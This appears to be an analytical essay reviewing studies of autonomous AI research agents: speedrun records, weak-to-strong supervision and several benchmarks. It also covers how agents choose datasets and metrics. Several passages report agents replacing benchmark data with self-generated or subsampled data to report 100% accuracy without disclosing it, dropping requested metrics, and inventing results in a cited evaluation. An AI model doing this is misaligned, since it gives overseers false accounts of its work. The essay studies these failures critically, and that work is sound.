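Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two agents attempted a version of the contest scored by the number of training steps needed to reach a target. Contestants may change only the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model's weights during training) and related settings, and a result has to clear a statistical noise floor. The agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

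The agents were good at tuning and combining published methods. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent could improve on the baseline. One important ingredient of Claude Code's record was Contra-Muon, a human invention that the agent found only after someone restarted it and it looked at the latest public entries. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check progress, but in one important early intervention they told the agents to keep improving on each new record and not stop once they had beaten 3,500 steps.

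In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported a larger experiment with 153 runs, 18 models and no internet access. The agents started from a training recipe that needed 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 cut this to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the latest human claim of 2,600. For a recipe to count as a record, eight models trained with it had to average a loss below 3.27859, compared with the official target of 3.28. A recipe no better than the target would pass by chance about one time in a thousand.

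This rule makes the recipes credible, but comparisons between agents and people are less reliable. Two runs of the same model with the same tools typically ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. The margin over the best human entry in May was 60 steps, so another two weeks with the same agents could easily have produced no record.

The speedrun clearly still has room for improvement, since people and agents keep finding faster recipes. It is less certain whether those recipes are useful elsewhere. METR warned that training at this scale probably looks very different from training a model with more than 100 billion parameters, and Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that the methods would scale or be used in real model training. Prime Intellect also found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs.

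Some agents tried to understand why a method worked. Kimi K3 recalculated the coefficients of a numerical step inside the optimiser to make the step almost exact, and the loss rose slightly, from 3.28684 to 3.28895. If this result holds up, optimiser designers would know that making the step more exact doesn't help. But the eight-run rule implies that the loss of a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.0013, so if each figure comes from one run, the difference of 0.0021 could easily be luck.

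### The Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents work on how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one, an open problem in AI safety. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. Experiments use a small model in place of the human supervisor.

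The metric is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (strong model's best score − weak teacher's score)

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 on a pair of small Qwen models. After five further days, the agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. If the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong model's best score, achieved by learning from correct answers, is 80%, a student with a PGR of 0.23 scores 64.6% and one with a PGR of 0.97 scores 79.4%.

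The agents worked for 800 hours in total, more than two people could work in a week. The comparison therefore shows what the money bought rather than how good each side is per hour. Still, the rise from 0.23 to 0.97 is far larger than any gain in the speedrun, and it leaves almost no room for improvement in a second study with the same models and data.

PGR on two small models is only useful as a stand-in for supervising much stronger ones, so transfer matters more here than in AlphaEvolve's mathematics. The web summary *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production* reports that the method gained only 0.5 points on a production version of Claude Sonnet, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that the agents had partly found what works for two particular Qwen models, though the account is second-hand and one failed transfer doesn't make the method worthless.

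People had chosen both the problem and the metric, PGR, so none of this was benchmark chasing by the agents. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly wrote in *Import AI 454* (Clark, 2026) that the only meaningful human role in the work was proposing research directions.

A follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, makes it harder to succeed on a single narrow score. Agents had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities. They worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. For deception, the best method also worked on a larger model and in a separate test with longer conversations. These results are better evidence of transfer than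 the Qwen scores, though public safety benchmarks are also proxies for safe behaviour.

### AIRS-Bench and ResearchGym

AIRS-Bench tests whether agents can beat published scores. Lupidi and colleagues built it from 20 tasks, each with a fixed problem, dataset and metric. They tested 14 combinations of a language model and a search procedure. Each combination ran at least ten times on every task, with 24 hours on one GPU per run. The agents didn't see the published score or the method behind it. At least one run beat the human state of the art on four tasks, and none did on the other sixteen.

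The four wins differ in what they show:

| Task | Human SOTA | Best agent | How the agent did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relation between two sentences (SICK), accuracy | 90.5% | 93.1% | combined two language models where the SOTA used one |
| Similarity of two sentences (SICK), correlation | 0.85 | 0.89 | combined scores from three models |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande), accuracy | 0.85 | 0.88 | trained a newer model in the standard way |
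| Ride-share forecasting, average error (lower is better) | 1.185 | 1.153 | trained a small network on the task's own data |

The first agent made 27% fewer mistakes than the published method, a substantial gain. But researchers have long known that combining models tends to raise accuracy. The published method's 90.5% accuracy came from a 2023 paper about faults in this kind of dataset, and its authors probably weren't trying to set a record. In the forecasting task, the state of the art was a general-purpose model that had never been trained on the ride-share data, so the agent's win mostly shows that training on the data helps.

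These agents competently did what they were told. If an agent had chosen SICK itself and presented the 93.1% as a discovery, the same result would be a good example of benchmark chasing.

No agent reached the theoretical ceiling of any task, and Lupidi and colleagues conclude that AIRS-Bench is far from saturated. This was reasonable for the agents they tested, which fell short of human scores on most tasks, but those agents used models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are old by late 2026 standards. The theoretical ceiling is also a poor measure of how much agents can still improve, because it is the best value the metric allows, without accounting for wrong labels.

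ResearchGym sets harder targets. Garikaparthi and colleagues took five papers that had won distinctions at leading conferences in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the datasets, scoring scripts and older baselines. The agent had to invent a method that beat those baselines. An agent running GPT-5 tried each task three times and succeeded in one of the 15 attempts.

That success was on a task about explaining time-series predictions, and the agent beat the paper's method on one of two metrics, scoring 0.589 against 0.463. On the second metric it scored 0.525, below both the paper's method (0.602) and the older baseline (0.573). Garikaparthi and colleagues report an 11.5% improvement over the baseline, which averages a 31% gain on one metric and an 8% loss on the other. The agent's method was new and differed from the withheld one, so the run may have produced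 a useful idea, but whether the method is better depends on which metric a user cares about.

Even with the target fixed, the agents kept to a narrow set of approaches. In more than 20 runs on a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, every method followed the same template under different names. On another task, the human authors collected thousands of documents to build a new dataset, while the agents always wrote text-matching rules. The agents still failed to beat the baselines when Garikaparthi and colleagues told them the core idea of the withheld method, so a lack of ideas wasn't the main obstacle.

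### Four tests for a fixed metric

These cases suggest four tests, which a project doesn't always have to pass together.

The first test is whether improving the metric is valuable in itself. A better mathematical bound or a smaller electricity bill is worth having even if nobody understands how the agent achieved it. Most machine-learning benchmarks fail this test because nobody needs the answers to their questions.

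Any project whose claim rests on a higher score also needs a benchmark with room for improvement. Designers can write the noise floor into a contest's rules, as with the speedrun's eight-run rule.

If the metric is a stand-in for the real goal, the third test is whether the gain transfers to something closer to that goal. Karpathy's larger model is a modest example. A transfer test works best when the agent can't see it during the search, because otherwise the agent will start to optimise that score too.

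The last test is whether the result explains anything. An explanation can be valuable even if the result doesn't transfer or raise the score. Suppose the spelling agent found that training on misspelt text makes no difference because the model already breaks misspelt words into familiar pieces. Its score wouldn't have changed, but other researchers would know to try something else. The agent that reports 93.8% on ordinary reviews fails the first, second and fourth tests, and it has already seen that the gain doesn't transfer to misspelt reviews.

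## Which benchmarks and metrics agents pick from a list

In AlphaEvolve, the speedrun and AIRS-Bench, people picked the target before the agent started. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) instead gave two open-source research agents, AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, a list of 20 benchmarks and asked each to choose four for evaluating a method of its own.

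Luo and colleagues invented a task that, as far as they knew, appeared nowhere on the internet. If they had used famous benchmarks, the agents' choices would have been hard to interpret. An agent might pick ImageNet because it is widely used, or because the images and labels were in its language model's training data.

### Twenty disguised datasets

Each item in the task is a row of coloured shapes. A hidden rule combines several conditions and accepts only the rows that meet all of them. A condition can concern how often a shape appears, which colour is at a certain position, whether a count is odd or even, or which of two shapes comes first. For example, a rule could accept only rows that have exactly three triangles and a red shape in the fourth position. A program learns from rows labelled "accept" or "reject" and then labels new ones.

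Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of this kind and ordered them from easiest to hardest. Each dataset differs from the one before it only in having a more complex rule, a larger set of symbols or longer rows. All have 1,000 test rows, a balanced mix of accepted and rejected rows, and accuracy as the metric.

The agents couldn't see this order, because the datasets had random five-letter names and Luo and colleagues shuffled the list before every run. The agents' only clue to difficulty was a state-of-the-art score next to each name, which the researchers had set by hand so that harder datasets had lower scores. In a second version of the experiment, the list had no scores.

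### AI Scientist-v2 and high published scores

For each version, Luo and colleagues had AI Scientist-v2 write 1,000 research ideas without running the experiments. The prompt asked for four benchmarks, but only 350 ideas named any when the list had scores, and 308 when it didn't. Those ideas drew on the five tiers of difficulty as follows:

| Difficulty | With SOTA scores | Without SOTA scores |
|---|---|---|
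| Easiest | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

These percentages seem to be shares of individual picks rather than of ideas, since 230 of 1,400 picks is 16.4% and no whole number of ideas out of 350 gives that figure. If so, an average idea included about 1.9 datasets from the easiest tier when the agent saw scores and 0.7 when it didn't. The averages don't show whether most ideas had two easy datasets or nearly half had only easy ones.

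The preference for easy datasets is far too strong to be chance. Luo and colleagues calculated a p-value below 10⁻³⁰, conservatively using the 350 ideas as the sample size instead of the 1,400 picks. The preference is less certain to hold for the roughly two-thirds of ideas that named no benchmark. If ideas influenced by the scores were more likely to name benchmarks, the 47.1% overstates the overall preference.

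Without scores, the agent saw only meaningless names, so it had no way to favour easy datasets. The 18.0% confirms that the disguise worked, but it isn't evidence that the agent would choose a balanced set of benchmarks if it knew how hard they were.

An agent choosing datasets where the state of the art is easiest to beat would have had little reason to prefer the easiest tier. Suppose the best published score is 95% on an easy dataset and 60% on a hard one, each with 1,000 test rows. A new method can gain at most 50 rows on the first and up to 400 on the second, although those 400 may be very hard to get. AI Scientist-v2 thus preferred datasets on which methods score high in absolute terms, rather than those where the best score is easiest to beat. These high-scoring datasets are also the closest to saturation, so choosing them can lead to uninformative research.

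Luo and colleagues also write that the agents avoid benchmarks on which their own methods perform well. The experiment can't support this claim, because neither agent had run its method before choosing.

A preference for high scores could be reasonable. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on these datasets, so a best published score of 55% might mean that the rule is hard to learn or that the labels are wrong. An agent that knows nothing else about a dataset could treat a score of 95% as evidence that the dataset is sound. This explanation could be tested by telling the agent that all the labels are correct. If it still preferred the easiest tier, worries about bad data would not be the reason.

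The agent's instructions were to justify its benchmarks partly by "how they align with your algorithm's strengths", which may have encouraged it to choose favourable ones. But the instructions also called for an algorithm that generalises across rule complexities, symbol sets and row lengths, and a mix of easy and hard datasets would test that better. Some ideas may have combined easy datasets with a very hard one for this reason, which would explain why the extreme tier got more picks than the hard tier.

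*RIDAR* (2026), which presents a system for detecting research misconduct by agents, defines "experiment design gaming" as setting up the task, metric or data before seeing any results so that the test favours the conclusion. AI Scientist-v2's choices fit this definition if the conclusion is that its method is accurate, but not if the conclusion is that its method beats the state of the art, because the easiest datasets leave the least room to improve on existing results.

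### Agent Laboratory and the order of the list

Agent Laboratory takes a researcher's idea through literature review, planning, experiments and a written report. Luo and colleagues ran it 1,000 times with scores and 1,000 times without. They stopped each run after data preparation because, in a pilot study, the agent didn't change its benchmarks after that stage. The agent chose benchmarks in 945 of the runs with scores and 927 of the runs without.

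Agent Laboratory chose the first four benchmarks on the list in 82.4% of the runs with scores and 79.6% of those without. These percentages count runs, so they aren't directly comparable with those for AI Scientist-v2. An agent choosing four benchmarks at random would pick the first four about once in 4,845 runs. The difference between the runs with and without scores is small enough to be due to chance, so there is no sign that Agent Laboratory used the scores.

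Since the list was in random order, Agent Laboratory favoured neither easy nor hard datasets. On a real website that puts the most downloaded datasets first, the same habit of taking the first four would lead an agent to popular ones, and someone who sees only its choices might conclude that it was chasing well-known leaderboards. A list can also leave out datasets. According to *AgentExpt* (2025), collections built for recommending datasets typically miss many that researchers use, because they take their candidates from public portals rather than from published papers.

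When AI Scientist-v2 saw no scores, it may likewise have taken the first four items from the shuffled list, which would also spread its picks evenly over the five tiers.

Experiments on other kinds of choice suggest that order matters most when an agent has little other basis for choosing. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), models chose between two software tools. When both descriptions were neutral, the OpenAI and DeepSeek models took the first tool in 80% to 97% of trials, but Claude took it in only 21%. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shopping agents took the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. The share rose to about 65% when one product had an advantage that the agents valued at less than 3% of the price.

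The length of the list also affects which option a model picks. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models questions with one correct answer among 5 to 160 options. As the number of options grew, the models became less accurate and increasingly favoured options near the start. Adding irrelevant text instead of more options did not consistently have this effect, so prompt length can't fully explain it.

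Lin and colleagues tried two remedies on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. One combined the model's answers to several shuffled versions of the list, and the other split the list into small groups and compared the winners. With 160 options, each raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. But there is no single correct choice of benchmarks, so the remedies might make an agent's choice more stable without making it better.

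Stronger models may have much less of this bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested models as judges that compare two answers. The first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents chose from a list of 48 titles. Position had little influence on most models when they couldn't see what others had chosen, and it influenced humans more. A newer agent might therefore not repeat Agent Laboratory's behaviour, and a person choosing from a long list of benchmarks might do no better.

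### Two equally good metrics

Luo and colleagues also tested whether agents report whichever metric makes their results look better. This required two metrics that were equally defensible but could disagree, so they invented both. Shape-weighted accuracy (SWA) gives more weight to rows with more kinds of shape:

SWA = (total weight of correctly labelled rows) / (total weight of all rows)

In shape-weighted accuracy (SWA), a row's weight is the number of different shapes in it, from one to four. If a program labels a four-shape row correctly and a one-shape row incorrectly, its ordinary accuracy is 50% and its SWA is 4/5, or 80%. Colour-weighted accuracy (CWA) weights each row by its number of different colours instead.

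To make the metrics disagree, Luo and colleagues put wrong labels on 30% of the test rows that contained all four shapes, which lowered SWA more than CWA. A simple baseline then scored 68.0% on SWA and 71.5% on CWA. In a second setting, they mislabelled 30% of the test rows that contained all four colours, and the baseline scored 66.6% on SWA and 61.6% on CWA. An agent choosing the more flattering metric would report CWA in the first setting and SWA in the second. In each setting, each agent had ten runs with SWA first in the prompt and ten with CWA first.

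When the prompt listed SWA first, Agent Laboratory reported only SWA in all 20 runs, including the ten in which SWA was the less flattering metric. When the prompt listed CWA first, the agent reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs and never reported CWA alone. The order therefore affected which metrics the agent reported, but the agent was not simply taking the first one listed.

The other three runs reported only SWA, and all three were in the setting where SWA looked better. This is the only sign in the experiment that the agent may have picked a metric because it made the results look better. With ten runs in each setting, a three-to-zero split could easily be luck (exact test, p ≈ 0.21). The logs of the SWA-first runs also show that the agent chose its metric during planning, before it had any results.

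AI Scientist-v2 reported both requested metrics in 22 of 40 runs. In 16 runs it reported neither and used other measures, such as the F1 score (a common alternative to accuracy), the training loss or a metric of its own. In the other two runs it reported only one of the requested metrics, both times the one that made its result look worse. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but when an agent replaces the requested metric, its result can't be compared with the published score.

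### Datasets the agents made themselves

Luo and colleagues designed a third experiment to catch agents that used the test data while developing their methods. They randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, in some runs only in the validation and test sets and in others in the training set too. A program that had learned the true rule perfectly would then match only 80% or 70% of the test labels. Chance would rarely change this by more than a percentage point, because the test set had 10,000 rows. The agents didn't know about the noise, and the prompt gave this limit as the state of the art.

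Each agent had 20 runs. AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its runs, 97.5% in a fourth and 80.3% in a fifth. Luo and colleagues found that in these five runs the agent had tested its method on a small part of the data or on a dataset it had generated, although the prompt included code for loading the full benchmark. They traced the four highest scores to this rather than to cheating with the test labels. The 80.3% score is close enough to the 80% limit that the difference could be due to chance.

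Generated data can easily produce a perfect score, because when an agent writes both the labeling rule and the rows, none of the labels are wrong. A subsample of a dataset with labeling errors would have to be tiny to produce one. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the chance that 20 randomly selected rows are all labeled correctly is about 1%.

Agent Laboratory replaced the data in two runs. In one it used a subset of the benchmark and scored 71%, just above the 70% limit. In the other it generated its own data and scored 66%. The logged reason was faster training or prototyping. The 66% score makes this believable, since an agent that invented a dataset to look good would probably have made an easier one.

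Luo and colleagues blame internal feedback that seems to reward quick solutions with high scores. This experiment doesn't test that explanation, but in a separate one they inverted the test scores of finished studies and found that the scores influence which study the agents select.

Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the change of data, and AI Scientist-v2's papers sometimes didn't either. Not disclosing the change is worse than choosing an easy benchmark, because readers can discount a result when they see the name of an easy benchmark, but they will think the agent has made a breakthrough if they see 100% on a benchmark with a published best of 80%.

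In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk about the study, Kasirzadeh (2025) said that the agents peeked at test data. The paper states that neither agent did, and its account of the 100% scores supports this.

Other evaluations have found similar gaps between what agents do and what they report. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites an independent evaluation of the AI Scientist that found invented numerical results and conclusions that the experiments didn't support. Newer agents may report their work more accurately. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the model calls and committed code behind their two papers and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Seven of the 11 people whose predictions they report had expected an agent to cherry-pick its results or search for a significant one.

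### Newer models and outdated knowledge

Nobody seems to have repeated Luo and colleagues' experiment on benchmark choice with 2026 models. Their version of AI Scientist-v2 wrote code with o3-mini, which is now far behind the best models, so the 47.1% and 82.4%, which come from two 2025 systems, shouldn't be applied to current agents.

The more recent *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) had models choose between research directions rather than benchmarks. It used only 80 pairs from 19 machine-learning papers, and the "correct" direction was the one a paper's author preferred.

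In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the task, related work and method from each of 300 published papers and asked them to plan the experiments. An AI judge compared each plan with the original and scored the choice of datasets from 0 to 5. The seven models averaged 1.85, and none scored above 2.2. They were much better at deciding what kinds of experiment to run. Claude, for example, scored 4.62 for its additional analyses and 2.01 for its datasets.

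A low score means a model's datasets poorly matched those the human authors used. Some of the alternatives may have been just as good, and the scores don't show whether they were easier, older or closer to saturation. GPT-5.2 was the judge and also got the highest dataset score of the seven models. Still, the results suggest that choosing data remained a weak point in models newer than those Luo and colleagues tested.

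One possible reason is outdated knowledge, since a language model learns about benchmarks from text written before its training ended. For example, an agent whose model's training data ended in August 2025 might still propose FrontierMath Tier 4 as a hard, open target in late 2026, after it had become saturated. This would be a factual mistake rather than benchmark chasing, because the agent would be trying to choose an informative target.

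This explanation is a conjecture, since no study seems to have tested it for benchmarks. Luo and colleagues' experiment couldn't test it because the agents had never seen the datasets and so had nothing to remember about them.

Some evidence suggests that agents also hold on to other kinds of outdated knowledge. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) made four attempts to have agents produce a machine-learning paper, and found that the agents kept defaulting to popular or outdated tools from their training data. One agent ignored an instruction to search for the latest version of a software library and installed a version familiar from its training data. Another ignored instructions about a dataset's particular structure and loaded it in a standard format. Even when Trehan and Chopra supplied documentation for the right library, the agent often attributed errors to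 that library and went back to the old version.

Agents that rely this heavily on old software may also rely on old leaderboards. A leaderboard error could also last longer, because it doesn't produce an error message, as outdated software often does. But these were only four attempts, with models from 2025, and none tested whether an agent could identify the current best score on a benchmark.

In Liu and colleagues' results, web search raised the average dataset score only from 1.85 to 1.86, which suggests that missing information isn't the main reason for poor dataset choices. The evidence is weak, because the models could use only resources published before a certain date, and the judge didn't score them on whether a benchmark still had headroom.

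A direct test would offer an agent real benchmarks, including some that became saturated after its model's training ended, and compare its choices with and without the current scores. Showing the scores would correct outdated knowledge but might not lead to better choices. When AI Scientist-v2 had access to the scores, its choices shifted towards the datasets with the least room for improvement.

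## What agents pursue when nobody gives them a metric

AI Scientist-v2 could favour datasets with high published scores because Luo and colleagues had shown it those scores. Many research questions have no benchmarks or scores. For example, someone who asks how a neural network stores a memory wants an explanation, and no metric measures how good that explanation is.

An agent without a metric has to judge its own progress. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, warn that its judgments may differ from those of human researchers. It may also pursue easier questions and then justify them as important, which they describe as a form of the streetlight effect. The name comes from a joke about a man who lost his keys elsewhere but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. An agent that chases benchmarks favors work that yields a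 score, but an agent without a benchmark can still settle for data it can generate in a minute or an experiment that is almost sure to work.

### Three questions with the findings withheld

Du and Chung's system, the Station, puts six agents into a simulated research community. Three run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. Each agent chooses its own direction, sends experiments to a coding assistant, and can read what the others have published in an internal archive. A run lasts 300 rounds, called ticks, and each agent acts once per round. The agents have no web access and nobody intervenes.

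The questions came from three papers selected for talks at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The first was whether a program trained to solve a box-pushing puzzle forms internal plans. The second was whether a language model's outputs have a simple hidden structure, so that combining its outputs for some texts can approximate its outputs for another. The third was how recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, represent what they have read. The agents got each question and the materials for studying it, but not the findings.

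Before the runs, Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 specific claims. At the end of a run, another agent reported the results in about 8,000 words. A GPT-5.5 grader counted a claim as recovered only if the report stated it and gave evidence for it. Du and Chung compared the Station with AI Scientist-v2, running on three models, and with Codex Multiagent-v2, an OpenAI system in which one agent delegates work to others.

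| Question | Claims | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a puzzle-solving program | 11 | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Structure in language-model outputs | 12 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 10 | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The grading seems sound for the planning question. One of that paper's authors graded six reports without knowing which system had written them or how the grader had scored them, and agreed with the grader on 64 of 66 judgments. The models' prior knowledge may have helped them a little, because the planning paper appeared in April 2025 and some of the models were trained on later text. But when asked directly, the models produced few of the findings.

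Du and Chung don't claim to know which part of the Station's design made it do better than the other systems. They gave those systems at least as much experiment time, so extra time doesn't explain the result, but the Station's mix of models from three companies might.

On the language-model question, the other systems recovered 86% to 97% of the claims that a simple structure exists, but at most 14% of the claims that it carries over to new continuations of a text. Du and Chung read this as a stronger streetlight effect, since these systems kept describing the structure without investigating what followed from it.

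### Memory scores in the recurrent-network task

The Station did worst on the recurrent networks, and the likely reason is that this task contained a score.

A recurrent network's state is a running summary of the inputs it has received. In this task, the network must repeat the input it received a fixed number of steps earlier. If the delay is three steps and the inputs are 5, 2, 7 and 4, the correct output at the fourth step is 5. The network should then drop the 5 from its state, because later outputs don't depend on it.

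How it forgets depends on the kind of network. A linear network updates its state by the rule

hₜ = W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ

where xₜ is the new input, hₜ is the state, and W and U are weights set by training. An input therefore contributes Wᵃ U x to the state a steps later. If the state were a single number and W were 0.8, the contribution would fall to 80%, 64%, 51% and 41% of its original size over four steps. Such a network can't keep the 5 at full strength for three steps and drop it at the fourth. A nonlinear network can suppress old information abruptly, for example by moving it into a region where it no longer affects the output. The source paper explains how this works.

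In this task the agents had to train the networks themselves, whereas in the other two they received a trained model to examine. Every trained network has a measurable recall error. Du and Chung report that the agents often concentrated on improving memory performance under limited capacity and paid less attention to how the networks represent and forget information. They suggest this direction was easier because a clear metric gave the agents feedback.

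The agents recovered 54% of the claims about trade-offs between remembering more features and remembering them for longer, and 61% of the claims about linear networks, but only 7% of those about nonlinear networks. A table of recall errors can show that a larger network remembers more but not how it forgets, and better recall alone did not count as evidence of abrupt forgetting under the grading rules. Still, the agents didn't neglect mechanisms altogether, because the claims about linear networks also concern representation and forgetting.

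Reports based on the first 100 ticks recovered more of the claims about nonlinear networks (26%) than reports based on all 300 (7%), while recovery of the trade-off claims rose from 44% to 54%. This would be expected if the agents drifted towards memory performance and the final reports reflected that. But there were only three nonlinear claims and three runs, so the fall amounts to about half a claim per run. Recovery at tick 100 also ranged from 0% to 59% across runs, so one unusual run could account for the fall.

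This was not a clear case of benchmark chasing, because the question also asked how networks balance competing demands on their memory, and experiments on limited capacity help to answer that. Du and Chung consider the direction scientifically valuable. The case is more useful as a warning that agents may still pursue a metric when nobody gives them one, since any experiment that trains a model produces a number they can try to lower.

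The explanation also depends on Du and Chung's reading of the agents' records, and the nonlinear findings may simply have been harder. A cleaner test would give some agents the same question with already trained networks. If those agents recovered much more about forgetting, the availability of a training score would be the likely cause.

### The Supervisor and Meta Reflection

The agents turned to memory performance even though Du and Chung had added two mechanisms to discourage drift.

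The Supervisor is an agent running on a GPT model that takes on the role after publishing a paper in the archive, and from then on can't run experiments or publish. After its first 20 ticks, every other agent must send the Supervisor a proposal explaining why a serious human researcher would care about its chosen direction. The agent also commits to that direction for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor checks on each agent regularly and rejects almost all requests to change direction early, but it may not suggest directions.

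Meta Reflection interrupts each agent every 50 ticks. For three turns, GPT-5.5 replaces the agent's usual model and reviews the agent's work as an outside expert. The system picks each review's theme at random from a pool. One theme is whether the agent abandons directions after a few failed experiments. Another is "attractor tasks", which take up effort and rarely lead to discoveries. Examples include building endless diagnostic tools and making small changes to the best existing method.

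In one planning run, an agent was studying how the puzzle-solving program keeps track of walls, which never move. After a review pointed out that this had little to do with planning, the agent applied the same analysis to the boxes.

Du and Chung then removed both mechanisms and ran the planning task three more times. Recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, a loss of about two claims out of 11. The drop was especially clear for experiments that altered the program's internal plan to see whether its behaviour changed. Those experiments depend on earlier results, and without the mechanisms the agents more often kept looking for new internal representations instead of using the ones they had found.

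The difference is large compared with the spread of the three original runs, which ranged from 71.7% to 80.8%. But with only three runs in each group, an exact permutation test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, even if every original run beat every run without the mechanisms.

Du and Chung removed the mechanisms together, so the result doesn't show which one helped. It also doesn't separate the effect of persistence from that of outside review. Without Meta Reflection, Claude and Gemini agents lose their regular reviews by GPT-5.5, and a second opinion from another model could help whether or not it encourages an agent to persist. The test doesn't cover the recurrent networks either, so nobody knows whether the agents would have drifted further towards memory scores without these mechanisms.

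Two other measurements are weaker evidence than they appear. The average project lasted 67.0 ticks with the mechanisms and 55.5 without them, but a rule that forbids most changes for 60 ticks will lengthen projects whether or not it improves them. Experiments that deepened or checked the agent's existing direction followed 71.7% of reflections, but such experiments make up much of any research project, so this figure means little without the corresponding one for ordinary periods.

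The timing also casts some doubt on the value of long persistence. The Station had recovered 72.4% of the planning claims by tick 100, before any agent could have completed two 60-tick commitments, and the next 200 ticks added less than half a claim.

Du and Chung were testing their own system, and Chung also co-wrote the planning paper. They set the claims before the runs and released the reports and agent dialogues, so others can check the grading. An independent team would still need to repeat the comparison.

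### Questions outside the source papers

Counting recovered claims gives an agent no credit for a good discovery that the human researchers didn't make. Du and Chung therefore had an author of the planning paper rate the 24 research proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave 18 of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5 and commented that they focused on minor details that would reveal little about the main question.

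The Station requires agents to explain in every proposal why it would interest human researchers, so they presumably did so for these 18. This fits the concern that agents justify easy questions as important. However, the agents may have sincerely misjudged what matters, and a low rating doesn't show that a question was easy.

The ratings come from one unnamed person with a stake in a particular approach to the question. They also leave out the proposals that matched the paper, so the 75% rated poor is a share of the remaining proposals, not of all the agents' proposals. Without ratings of human proposals, it's hard to know how unusual the figure is.

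Two other tasks had no source paper. One was about subliminal learning, in which a model that prefers cats writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists starts to prefer cats too. The agents found that the transfer failed when the second model learned through a large set of added weights, but returned when they trained only the model's first 14 layers. At one size, this restriction raised the preference for cats from 4.4% to 30.2%. Du and Chung repeated the experiment with four other animals, and the restriction helped every time. As far as they know, the finding is new.

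Another result from the same task has held up less well. The agents found that transfer was strongest at an intermediate size, and human researchers independently reported the same pattern. But later work by Lawrence Feng, which Du and Chung cite, shows that the pattern disappears when the learning rate suits each size and there is enough training data.

The agents' other task was to find what causes models to misdescribe pictures and how to reduce these errors. They halved the output of one component in the last two layers, which raised a model's score from 28 to 35 out of 40. Du and Chung measured the same model on 1,000 new examples and found a rise from 88.4% to 89.2%, a gain of 0.8 points compared with 17.5 on the original 40. The original examples were evidently harder than the new ones, which may account for part of the difference. The change also helped three other models, one of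 them by 12.7 points.

These are real successes at open-ended work, but people gave the agents a good deal of direction. In the subliminal-learning task, Du and Chung suggested lines of investigation, such as varying the training settings, and picked out the promising findings by hand.

### Shadow evaluations

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the two rejected papers for Kirgis and colleagues in what they call shadow evaluations, so named because the agent works on a question that human researchers have already studied in an unpublished paper. The questions had no leaderboard, and how the agents narrowed them shows what they did without one.

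One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but after some basic positive results with one, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It had also hoped to show that changing a trait would affect behaviour it hadn't trained, but dropped that claim when an early test showed no effect.

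The other question concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models can become less accurate when new data differ from the old, and the correct answers that would reveal the problem may arrive months later. The agent had to use the special features of these models to design an alarm for harmful changes in the data. It considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. In its paper, the agent then argued that such an alarm could not beat general-purpose methods. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called the inference from a few failed attempts "a huge leap".

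A small test can easily lead an agent to drop a good idea. Suppose an approach works, but the agent's test is so small that it would detect this only 40% of the time. An agent that gives up after one failed test will discard the approach 60% of the time. If two of its six approaches work and the tests are independent, it will discard both 36% of the time and might conclude that nothing works. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis and repeatedly rejected hypotheses early, which left them with their weakest one.

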